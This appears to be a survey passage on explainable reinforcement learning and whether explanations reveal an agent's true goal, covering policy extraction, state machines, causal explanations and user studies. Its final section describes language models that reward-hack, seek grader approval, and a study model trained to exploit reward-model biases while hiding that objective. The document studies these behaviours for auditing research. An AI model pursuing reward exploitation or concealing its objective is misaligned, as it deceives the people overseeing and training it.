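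A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. The simplest way to get one is to record the network playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This often works badly because the tree eventually makes a mistake the network would not have made and ends up in states missing from the recordings.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that deals with this by letting the tree play. For every state the tree reaches, VIPER looks up what the network would have done there and adds that action to its data. It then fits a new tree to all the data and repeats the process with that tree. At the end it keeps the tree that did best.

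Before each fit, VIPER also resamples the data, weighting each state by the gap between the network's best and worst Q-values, the same gap HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The delivery robot's weight is 25 at the top of the stairs and 6.1 at the junction, so if both were equally common in the data, the stairs would appear about four times as often after resampling. A small tree can't copy everything the network does, and the weights make it most accurate in states where a mistake could lose the most reward.

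In Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21, the same as the network. An older algorithm without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes for that score. The network worked from the screen, while the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed. Tree sizes varied between tasks. A tree with three nodes could keep a pole upright on a moving cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than its network (4,014 against 4,189).

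Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check for safety. A thousand nodes doesn't prevent that, but it does make a tree hard for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can look up which tests led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't do a deep tree's calculations themselves.

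### How a faithful copy can mislead

Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity either by how often it picks the same action as the network or by how close its score comes to the network's. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which these measures rank two surrogates in opposite orders. In a numerical version of it, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, with a prize of 30 down a side passage near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The network goes left and turns into the passage. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turn but gets nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but gets 29.5.

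Bastani and colleagues use the example to argue against judging a surrogate by how often it agrees with the network. Their argument is reasonable if the surrogate is meant to replace the network. But the second surrogate would badly mislead someone who wants to know the network's objective, because it goes for a different prize while getting nearly the same score.

Both measures also depend on which states the researchers sample. In a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checks logical formulas then searched all allowed starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake. After Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses. The proof covers only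 the tree, and they could not say whether the network has other failures.

The weighting can also mislead readers about the agent's goal. In the earlier example, an agent whose only goal is to reach the end of the level would lose very little by climbing to a coin on the way. The state where it could climb has a weight of 0.2, compared with 9 for a state where an enemy blocks the way. A tree that climbed to the coin would therefore fit the weighted data almost as well as one that ran past, and someone reading it would conclude that the network collects coins.

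### A network as a state machine

Some networks have a memory, a list of numbers that they update at every step, so their next move depends on more than the current screen. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turn such a network into a finite state machine, where each state has an action and, together with the next observation, determines the next state.

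Koul and colleagues first train two small networks to compress and reconstruct the agent's memory and what it extracts from the screen. Each unit in the compressed version can only be −1, 0 or 1. They then insert these networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through this coarse code. If the modified agent plays worse, they retrain it to match the original. Next, they run the agent and record every code that occurs and which codes follow which. Finally, they merge states in the resulting state machine wherever this leaves its behavior unchanged.

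| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Distinct observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed series of moves. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching it. The low score in Breakout shows how a surrogate can fail in rare states. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine never pressed it.

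In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same action whatever came before, so it looks like a simple set of reflexes. Danesh, Koul and colleagues, from the same group at Oregon State University, cast doubt on such readings in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020). They found that merging had combined unrelated moments of the game, and then went back to the large machines to look for decision points, the states where the next step depends on the screen.

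One large state machine for Pong had a single important decision point, reached once per round. Its choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score held up. They ended with a fixed series of moves that still scored 21. The same thing happened in all seven Atari games they tried, including Space Invaders, where one machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. They compare the original policies to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

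One Pong policy yielded two simple machines with perfect scores, one that reacts to the screen and one that ignores it. The second is a different policy from the network's. It shows that the agent did not need the screen to win, but the agent may still have tracked the ball. All seven games were deterministic, so the ball always came the same way, and even a policy that tracked it might have kept a perfect score after the same pruning. In Lunar Lander, which involves chance, pruning removed only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points.

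### The tree that followed the wall

A tree that chooses the actions itself can't differ from the policy it explains. Such trees are hard to train because their tests are all-or-nothing. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no actions, which gives the training algorithm no information about which direction is better. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called SYMPOL. The tree uses all-or-nothing tests when it acts, and the algorithm replaces them with a smooth curve only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. The critic is still an ordinary network, but the finished agent doesn't use it.

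The SYMPOL paper compares SYMPOL with trees extracted from a network by a simplified version of VIPER. The third column gives the drop in reward, in standard deviations, between the trained model and the one people would read.

| Policy | Average nodes | Drop in reward | Lunar Lander score | Pendulum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.31 | 241 | −191 |
| Extracted tree, up to 5 levels | 60.3 | 3.45 | −197 | −1,251 |
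| Extracted tree, up to 8 levels | 291.6 | 2.53 | −150 | −854 |
| SYMPOL tree | 50.5 | −0.02 | −57 | −323 |

SYMPOL trains its tree directly instead of converting a network into one, so it avoids conversion losses. However, its tree controls the lander far worse than the network does. The tree also doesn't show what the network has learned, since the two were trained separately.

Marton and colleagues then read one of their trees to find out what it had learned. The task was DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent sees a 3-by-3 block of squares, and each node of the tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain square.

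The agent solved the task every time, but Marton and colleagues could see from the tree that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or look for the goal. When they put the goal and the lava in random places, the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way. After the tree was retrained with random positions, it had rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and it solved the random levels.

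The researchers inferred from the policy how the agent would fail, and an experiment confirmed it. Most explanations of agents lack this kind of evidence. But the test was an easy one, because DistShift is designed to catch agents that learn the wrong thing, and a goal that never moves is an obvious thing to check. Anyone who thought of moving the goal would have discovered the networks' failure just as quickly. Reading the tree is more useful when nobody has thought of the right experiment.

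Marton and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization. That seems slightly off, since an agent with a misgeneralized goal should still pursue the wrong goal competently, and this one got stuck. "Follow the wall" describes its moves well, but there is no sign that it was trying to get anywhere.

The method worked because the tree was small and its inputs already had names. A node that tests for "lava in the square ahead" is easier to understand than one that tests the brightness of a single pixel. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models struggle with images and text. A developer could put an object detector in front of the tree, but then a network that people can't interpret would determine what counts as lava or a goal.

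### Causal graphs that contain the goal

People often explain an action by what it leads to, and a causal graph can show those effects. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) use hand-drawn causal graphs to explain agents in simple tasks and in a cut-down version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In the StarCraft graph, arrows run from workers to supply depots, from depots and barracks to the size of the army, and from the army to destroyed enemy units and buildings. Each arrow corresponds to an action, such as building a depot. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's experience to estimate how strongly each action affects each quantity.

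Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The program follows the arrows from both actions and looks for a difference. The agent has one depot, and according to the estimated equations it should have three before a barracks becomes the better choice. The program answers that the agent built a depot to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

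The last part of this answer comes from a definition, not from evidence about the agent. Madumal and colleagues define the goal as whatever is at the end of the graph, where the reward is. Their method would give the same explanation for an agent that had come to build depots for their own sake, as Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys, because depots lead to a bigger army whatever the agent's reason for building them.

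A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), concedes that the earlier explanations model the game and not the agent's policy, so they can show that an action was sensible but not what led the agent to pick it. The new version adds a surrogate decision tree and mentions only causes that also appear in the tree's tests. The explanations now draw on the agent's own behavior, but the goal still comes from the hand-drawn graph.

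Both versions helped people. In the first study, with 120 participants, causal explanations led to better predictions of the agent's next action and more satisfaction than the alternatives, but did not significantly increase trust. The second, with 90 participants, also found an improvement over two other kinds of explanation. An explanation of why an action makes sense can help people predict a competent agent, but it stops helping when the agent does something that makes no sense.

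### The Amidar agent

One of DARPA's teams encountered such an agent in the CAMEL project, which Charles River Analytics ran with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University. The team wanted causal models of the agent's decisions as well as of the game. It planned to change one thing in a game, hold the rest constant and see whether the agent acted differently. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe what happened in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*.

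The team spent a week playing 1980s video games and chose Amidar, the game in which Atrey and colleagues later tested saliency maps. Their deep Q-network learned to finish all or most of the first level. It also seemed clever, because it sometimes moved toward an enemy and then turned into a side street at the last moment. The team hoped to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on".

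The explanations made no sense, and the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations. After a long search for errors in their software, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and the score collapsed every time. They concluded that the agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing between moves. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done if the scene had gone differently.

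Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) report controlled experiments in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before the game began. This left the agent closer to completing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. When they filled in segments or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering new ground. Its network kept predicting far more reward than the agent collected.

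Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each kind of change to check whether the changed games were just harder. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random starting positions, so difficulty was not the main reason the original agent did so badly on those two changes. With enemies removed, even the new agent earned only 14%, so the original agent's poor play without enemies is weaker evidence of memorization than it first appears.

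The team next tried warning users instead of explaining individual moves. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) built a display that showed how wrong the agent's reward forecast was, how far the current situation was from anything in its training, and how the agent would do if the game changed slightly. In a study with 18 people, those who had the display rated the system as significantly more acceptable (p = 0.03). The abstract also reports a significant increase in trust, but the test result in the paper falls just short of significance (p = 0.058). People with the display were only slightly better at predicting how the agent would perform.

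### A teammate with planted faults

CAMEL's final study used the team's version of StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three enemies and the player can leave one group to an AI. An early attempt had limited success because the game needed a very sophisticated AI, and nobody could explain one to a novice in the hour available. For the final study, the researchers used simpler agents and planted faults in them. One agent, for example, stopped shooting and walked toward the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter and the number of marines was odd. The faults affected about a third of the waves.

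The explanations came from a separate causal model of the agent's choices, with inputs that players could understand, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Participants played alone, then with the AI, then with the AI after studying the explanations. Druce and colleagues report that participants' understanding and results improved with the explanations, and they found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Some players learned to position their own marines so that enemies left the bottom left quarter, which kept the AI working.

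This is good evidence that causal explanations can teach people when an agent will fail. The participants learned what triggered a fault, but the study did not test whether they could work out what the agent was trying to achieve.

Participants' own theories about the AI's behavior were often wrong. One thought the AI was "scared of the big enemies", and others saw plans and tactics in simple behavior such as attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because no human would fail in that way. These experienced players readily attributed goals to the agent when a short rule would have described its behavior better.

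### When there is no stable objective to find

Druce and colleagues conclude that some agents can't be meaningfully explained because there is nothing meaningful to say about why they act. This goes a little too far, because "It repeats the moves that earned reward in this situation during training" is an explanation, and probably a correct one for the Amidar agent, even though it doesn't mention a goal.

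Most explanation methods will suggest a goal whether or not the agent is pursuing one. A causal graph of Amidar would have points as its final outcome, and a clip of the agent turning into a side street would look like an escape. A developer should therefore check that an agent responds sensibly to small changes before asking what it is pursuing.

Failing that check does not prove that the agent has no objective, since an agent whose objective was to cover the board might also stand still if it failed to recognize the situation. Witty and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They compared the network's internal activity in the changed games with its activity in training, and the agent played worst in the situations where the two differed most. Whether the agent lacks the objective or fails to recognize the situation makes little difference for predicting what it will do in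 those situations.

Having an objective also seems to be a matter of degree. Witty and colleagues trained another agent with the same reward and type of network, but started every game with 50 random moves. This agent earned almost twice as much reward as the original in the changed games. When an enemy started a few steps out of place, the new agent did nearly as well as one trained entirely under that condition. A claim about either agent's objective would have to specify which changes that agent can cope with.

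## Can people name an agent's goal from an explanation?

Players in the CAMEL study attributed plans and fears to a teammate that followed a few simple rules. To test whether explanations lead people to the right goal, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a test in which researchers train several agents in one environment, each on a different reward function. People see an explanation of one agent's decision and pick that agent's goal from a list.

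Gyevnar and Towers want tests with right and wrong answers because many user studies only ask people how well they think they understand. Predicting an agent's next move also has a right answer, but an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone can predict a move without knowing what it is for. Asking people to name the goal doesn't suit explanations that already state it, as Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations do.

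### Four ways to play Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and three colleagues ran the test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each on a different reward:

| Goal | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for every step alive |
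| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive |

The researchers included the last goal to see whether people can recognize behavior that makes no sense to a human player. They recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Prolific, and each person answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent did in a similar past situation, and another was a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two explained only the agent's next action, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a SARFA saliency map.

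The last row of the results shows what to expect from 100 people who guess at random.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 1 of 4 right | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

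People who saw saliency maps were about as good at naming the agent's goal as people who had seen nothing. This fits the earlier example of the parcel, the pit and the poster, which all look the same on a saliency map.

People did much better with the videos, but the videos are recordings of the agent playing. No group in the study watched ordinary clips or went without an explanation, so the 53% may only reflect how well people can tell these agents apart by watching them. The researchers had also chosen goals that should produce visibly different play.

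### What gave a goal away

People given reward forecasts identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals, close to guessing. The researchers point out that losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs alone. To tell the other three apart, they had to work out how often each kind of reward would arrive.

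The minus signs come from how the designers wrote the reward, and they could have written it differently without changing what the agent should do. Suppose that the run ends when the agent loses a life, on step $T$, and that the discount factor is 0.99. The return is then

$-0.5\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{T-1}) = -50 + 50 \times 0.99^{T}$

If the agent instead received 49.5 points on the fatal step and nothing before it, its return would be $50 \times 0.99^{T}$. The two returns always differ by 50, so the same policy is best under both rewards. A participant looking for minus signs would find none in the second reward.

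With descriptions of the next action, participants also did well on only one goal, survival, which they identified 46.5% of the time. They averaged about 23% on the other three. The survival score was high partly because participants chose that answer often. They gave it for 144 of the 400 descriptions, so they would have been right on about 36% of the survival questions even if the descriptions had been uninformative.

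For the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that people and networks disagree about which objects matter for a given goal. That may be true, but random guessing would also make the most common answer wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

The errors with videos are easier to understand. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, only 41 of 100 answers were correct, and 46 named pills and ghosts instead. A player clearing the maze of dots also runs over energy pills. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 28 answers named pills and ghosts, perhaps because a short clip of an agent heading for a ghost could show it hunting the ghost or trying to die.

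### Confidence without accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in every answer, and later rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Share of these that were correct | Average rating of understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
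| Description of next action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

People rated descriptions of the next action almost as helpful as the videos, but those who read the descriptions were correct about half as often. Reward forecasts got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. A developer who relied on user ratings to choose between action descriptions and reward forecasts would pick the one that led to fewer correct answers.

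Participants' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy only when they saw the videos. In that condition, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding five answers marked "very unconfident". With descriptions of the next action, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

### A ship the agent could not see

Other studies have changed what an agent can perceive. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders and hid the player's own ship from one of them. With extra training, this agent scored almost as well as the normal one, and people could not identify it by watching. Other blind spots were less suitable because an agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not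 see the barriers learned where they were anyway.

The explanations were counterfactual states, altered frames in which the agent would have acted differently. The agent's network turns each frame into 256 numbers and chooses an action from them. The researchers' program searches a compressed version of those numbers for a small change that would lead to a different action, and a second network draws a frame to match. In the altered frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, because its position could not affect the agent's actions.

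Thirty people saw these generated frames. For another 30, the program searched 25 million recorded steps for a similar moment when the agent had acted differently, and showed that real frame instead. None of the participants were machine learning experts. They first watched a video of each agent, then studied 20 explained frames. Both before and after studying the frames, they said which agent had a malfunction and what it could not see.

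| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the blind spot after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody in either group had named the blind spot from the videos. Both groups followed the same procedure, so the gap between them afterwards is good evidence that the generated frames helped. The fall from 19 to 14 could be chance (p = 0.14), but participants often found the real frames confusing. Even 25 million steps often contained no close match, so a real frame might differ from the original in many ways at once. In one example the flawed agent's ship had moved, which hid what participants were looking for.

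These participants identified what an agent could not see. Both agents were trained to get a high score, so the study did not test whether people could identify an agent's goal. Participants also knew that exactly one agent had a fault, and they chose the blind spot from a list of four objects.

Generated frames could in principle also help people identify an agent's goal. If moving the coin never changed a CoinRun agent's action but moving the end wall did, a viewer would have reason to doubt that the coin was the agent's goal. But a network trained on the original levels to generate frames would probably move the two together, because the coin is always near the wall in those levels.

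### Which objects matter to the agent

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual frames to explain agents trained on different rewards. One of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on the game's normal score, which gives the most points for blue ghosts. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned 1 point for every step on which no ghost killed it.

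They drew the altered frames by adapting an image-translation network that others had tuned on photographs of faces. The network learned, for example, to turn a frame in which the agent goes left into a similar one in which it goes right. These three agents took the stated action in 46% to 59% of the new frames, so the method was wrong about their response roughly half the time. For Olson and colleagues' method, the figure was 20% to 28%.

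In the study, 81 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five important moments from each agent's play and the action it took in each. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other two also saw altered frames from one of the two methods. Participants then chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned a point for each agent when they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pac-Man as well did not count against them, because every agent needs to know where Pac-Man is.

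| Explanation | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' frames | 28 | 1.18 |
| Huber and colleagues' frames | 23 | 1.65 |

Random choices would score about 0.3 on average, since only two of the 21 ways to choose one or two objects from six earn a point. People who saw no altered frames did better than that, and Huber and colleagues' altered frames roughly doubled the score (p = 0.001). The frames did not make people more satisfied.

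The explanations also did not help people use what they had learned. When participants had to choose which agent would score the most points or survive the longest, all three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know more about the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent trained on the normal score survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone could correctly identify both agents' goals and still assume that surviving longer earns more points.

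Huber and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of saliency maps, in which people got 37% of the possible points, and with Septon and colleagues' study of reward bars, where the figure was 60%. The comparison is rough because Septon and colleagues asked which of two reward components an agent preferred, a question people are much more likely to get right by guessing.

### After-action reviews

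The Oregon State researchers who had tested reward bars and saliency maps came to think that people also needed a procedure for using an explanation. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army has used since the 1970s to discuss training exercises. In their version, a facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective to the person assessing the agent. For each decision, the assessor then says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why it happened, and suggests what the agent should do differently. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons.

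The agent in these studies plays a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. It plans by building a tree of predictions about what each purchase would lead to, and the explanation shows part of that tree. In an early comparison with 22 people, Dodge and colleagues found that those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from those who saw only the agent's evaluation of each immediate action.

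In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then tested the procedure with 65 people who knew this kind of game but had never studied AI. Everyone saw the same explanations, which contained ten known errors, and about half followed the review procedure. In one error, the agent predicted that a building would produce two units in a round, when the rules allow only one. The errors arose naturally in training, although the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

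| | With review procedure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real errors | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences are statistically significant. People who used the procedure found about three times as large a share of the errors as people who didn't. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find a given error, but that figure is an odds ratio. They also spent longer on the task, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the errors in a two-hour session.

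Alan Fern, one of the researchers, told AIhub in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that the results impressed DARPA, which funded the team for another year. Finding false predictions is useful to a test operator. But the facilitator tells the assessor the agent's objective in the second step, before the assessor looks at any of the agent's decisions. If a facilitator said that the CoinRun agent's objective was to get the coin, an assessor who saw the agent run past a coin would probably report a mistake in pursuing it. The procedure would test whether assessors can find the objective if they were asked to name it themselves and revise their answer after every decision.

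### When the answer key is wrong

The goal-identification studies count an answer as correct if it matches the training reward. Gyevnar and Towers explicitly treat the reward an agent was trained to maximize as its goal. This is a reasonable shortcut when people see the agent in the game it trained on, since an agent that scores well there must at least act as if it wanted the reward. The shortcut fails when the agent has learned a different goal.

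Suppose a study included the CoinRun agent, with "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" among the answers. An explanation would score 100% if it led everyone to choose the coin and 0% if it led everyone to choose the end of the level, even though the second answer correctly describes what most of these agents do when the coin is moved. Ranking methods this way would favor those that describe the training reward, which the developer already knows.

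The answer a study counts as correct can be doubtful even when the environment doesn't change. Huber and colleagues took blue ghosts to be the right answer for the agent trained on the game's normal score. Yet Septon and colleagues' agent, trained with the same relative rewards and an added penalty for dying, valued ghosts least. The two agents learned by different methods, so Huber and colleagues' agent may well have hunted ghosts, but the relative rewards alone do not establish that it did.

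Choosing from a list of goals is easier than a real investigation. A participant who sees minus signs and knows that only one of the four goals involves a penalty can pick the right answer. A developer investigating an unfamiliar agent has no such list, and the true goal may be one that nobody would think of. For example, few people would have listed "reach the key icons in the corner of the screen" as a possible goal of Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent.

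Most participants were not experts, and several people in the goal-identification study said that the explanations or the task confused them. Developers would probably learn more from reward forecasts than these participants did, because understanding the forecasts requires knowing what a reward is. Expertise is less likely to help with saliency maps, which are just as ambiguous to an expert.

The agents also made moves that did not serve their goals. An agent that runs into a ghost by mistake while trying to survive looks like one whose goal is to die. The researchers suggest using better algorithms and up to 20 times as much training. This would make the agents' behavior clearer in the ordinary game, but it would not show whether they had learned the intended goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, were already good at their original levels without having learned it.

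### Testing explanations on agents with the wrong goal

A better study would use agents that learned the wrong goal, explain their behavior only in the situations they trained on, and ask participants to predict what the agents would do elsewhere. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to this design. Participants watched ten clips of an agent moving through a grid of rooms, all in the training environment. They then saw the agent start in a different room, where it performed poorly, and either predicted whether it would reach its goal or picked its real path from three videos.

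In a test by Frost and colleagues, one group saw random clips of the agent and another saw clips of critical states. A third group saw clips in which a separate program steered the agent to an unusual place and then let it act on its own. The third group gave better answers on one of the two tasks. The researchers note that the method is unlikely to help when the agent could never reach the new situation in the training environment. This applies to CoinRun, because no series of moves in an original level leads to a level with the coin somewhere else. The test was also about whether the agent would succeed, and it included no rival goal that the agent might be pursuing instead.

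*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no list of goals. A code-writing language model receives a faulty agent and one explanation method, tries to repair the agent, and is scored on how well the repaired agent performs. For comparison, it also attempts the repair with no explanation method and with a plain description of the fault. The plan has not yet produced results.

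Rachum and colleagues say that several of their planned faults are cases of goal misgeneralization. Many of the others are mistakes in the reward or the discount factor, where the agent does what its faulty training encouraged. A good repair also doesn't prove that the model identified the agent's goal. It could fix a CoinRun agent by moving the coin around and retraining the agent, which is a sensible precaution even when the agent's goal is unknown.

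To test this directly, researchers could train two groups of CoinRun agents, one with the coin always at the end of the level and the other with coins in random places. Before recruiting participants, they would run every agent in hundreds of changed levels and record how often it went for the coin. These records, not the reward function, would determine the correct answers. The researchers would keep only agents that play the original levels equally well, and add a few that have memorized routes and pursue no particular goal.

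Participants would see explanations from the original levels only. They would describe the agent's goal in their own words, then predict what it will do when the coin is on a side platform. A comparison group would watch plain clips for the same length of time. The study would need to include both kinds of agent, because otherwise a suspicious participant could score 100% by always answering that the agent will ignore the coin. It would also need several separately trained agents of each kind, in case an explanation happens to reveal the goal of only one of them. If each person judged one agent, detecting a rise from 50% to 65% correct would take about 170 people per group.

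Some methods would need new agents. A fair test of reward bars, for example, would require agents that choose moves by Q-value, but Langosco and colleagues trained theirs with an actor-critic algorithm. Researchers would have to check that the new agents also learn the wrong goal. Both developers and novices should take part, and half of each group could follow a review procedure in which nobody tells them the objective.

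If the two kinds of agent play the original levels in the same way, people who watch plain clips should do no better than chance at telling them apart. An explanation could help, because the network of an agent that fetches coins from random places has to respond to the coin's position, while that of an agent that always runs to the end does not. But an explanation could also make people less accurate than the clips would. In Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, a coin raised the critic's value estimate, and a participant who saw this would probably have predicted that the agent would fetch the coin.

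## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Few studies have tested explanations of game agents against a goal known in advance. Researchers have run several such tests on language models since 2025, usually after deliberately training a hidden goal or habit into the model. They needed different tools because language models lack much of what the earlier methods rely on.

### What changes when the agent writes text

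A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its state is everything it has read and written so far. Long conversations are almost never identical, so a belief map or policy graph would have a new entry for nearly every one. Most individual token choices also matter little, since a different word often leads to the same answer.

Developers often train these models without a critic. They have the model answer the same question several times and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. This training produces no value estimates that could be shown as reward bars or forecasts.

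The reward comes from a grader. The grader may be a program that tests code the model writes, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Unlike the reward for collecting a coin, a reward model's preferences cannot be read from a file.

A language model may also have learned about graders from its training text. It can therefore learn to pursue the grader's approval, an objective that the CoinRun agent could not represent. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues approval behaves like one that pursues the task.

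Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the explanation that the other methods try to construct.

### What carries over

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares its method with ODIN, a reward model with two outputs. One is meant to capture an answer's length and the other its quality, so that developers can discard the length output. This resembles the reward decomposition used in earlier work, but it splits up the reward model's score and doesn't show what the trained model pursues.

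Policy summaries have a closer counterpart in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used an auditing program called Petri to hold conversations with a model from 106 starting instructions. The study kept the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior. This ranking depends on the program's criteria for such behavior rather than on the agent's own value estimates, as in HIGHLIGHTS.

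Researchers still look for readable features inside the network, as Hilton and colleagues did with an agent trained on CoinRun. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which splits the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Decision trees are the least suited to language models, because free text has no short list of named inputs for a tree to test.

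### A model with a secret

The best-known test with a planted objective comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that recommend a movie. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases. One of the 52 was that reward models heavily penalize any admission that such flaws affect a model's behavior, so the model could also pursue its objective by hiding it.

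The researchers left a few biases out of the later training, so the model had read about them but never practiced exploiting them. Exploiting these biases too would suggest that the model aims for a high score rather than following a list of separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this check on their own version of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3, and found that it did exploit the held-out biases. A version that had only imitated high-scoring answers generalized less well. The replication used pairs of better and worse answers instead of full reinforcement learning, so it shows that a model can acquire such an objective, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

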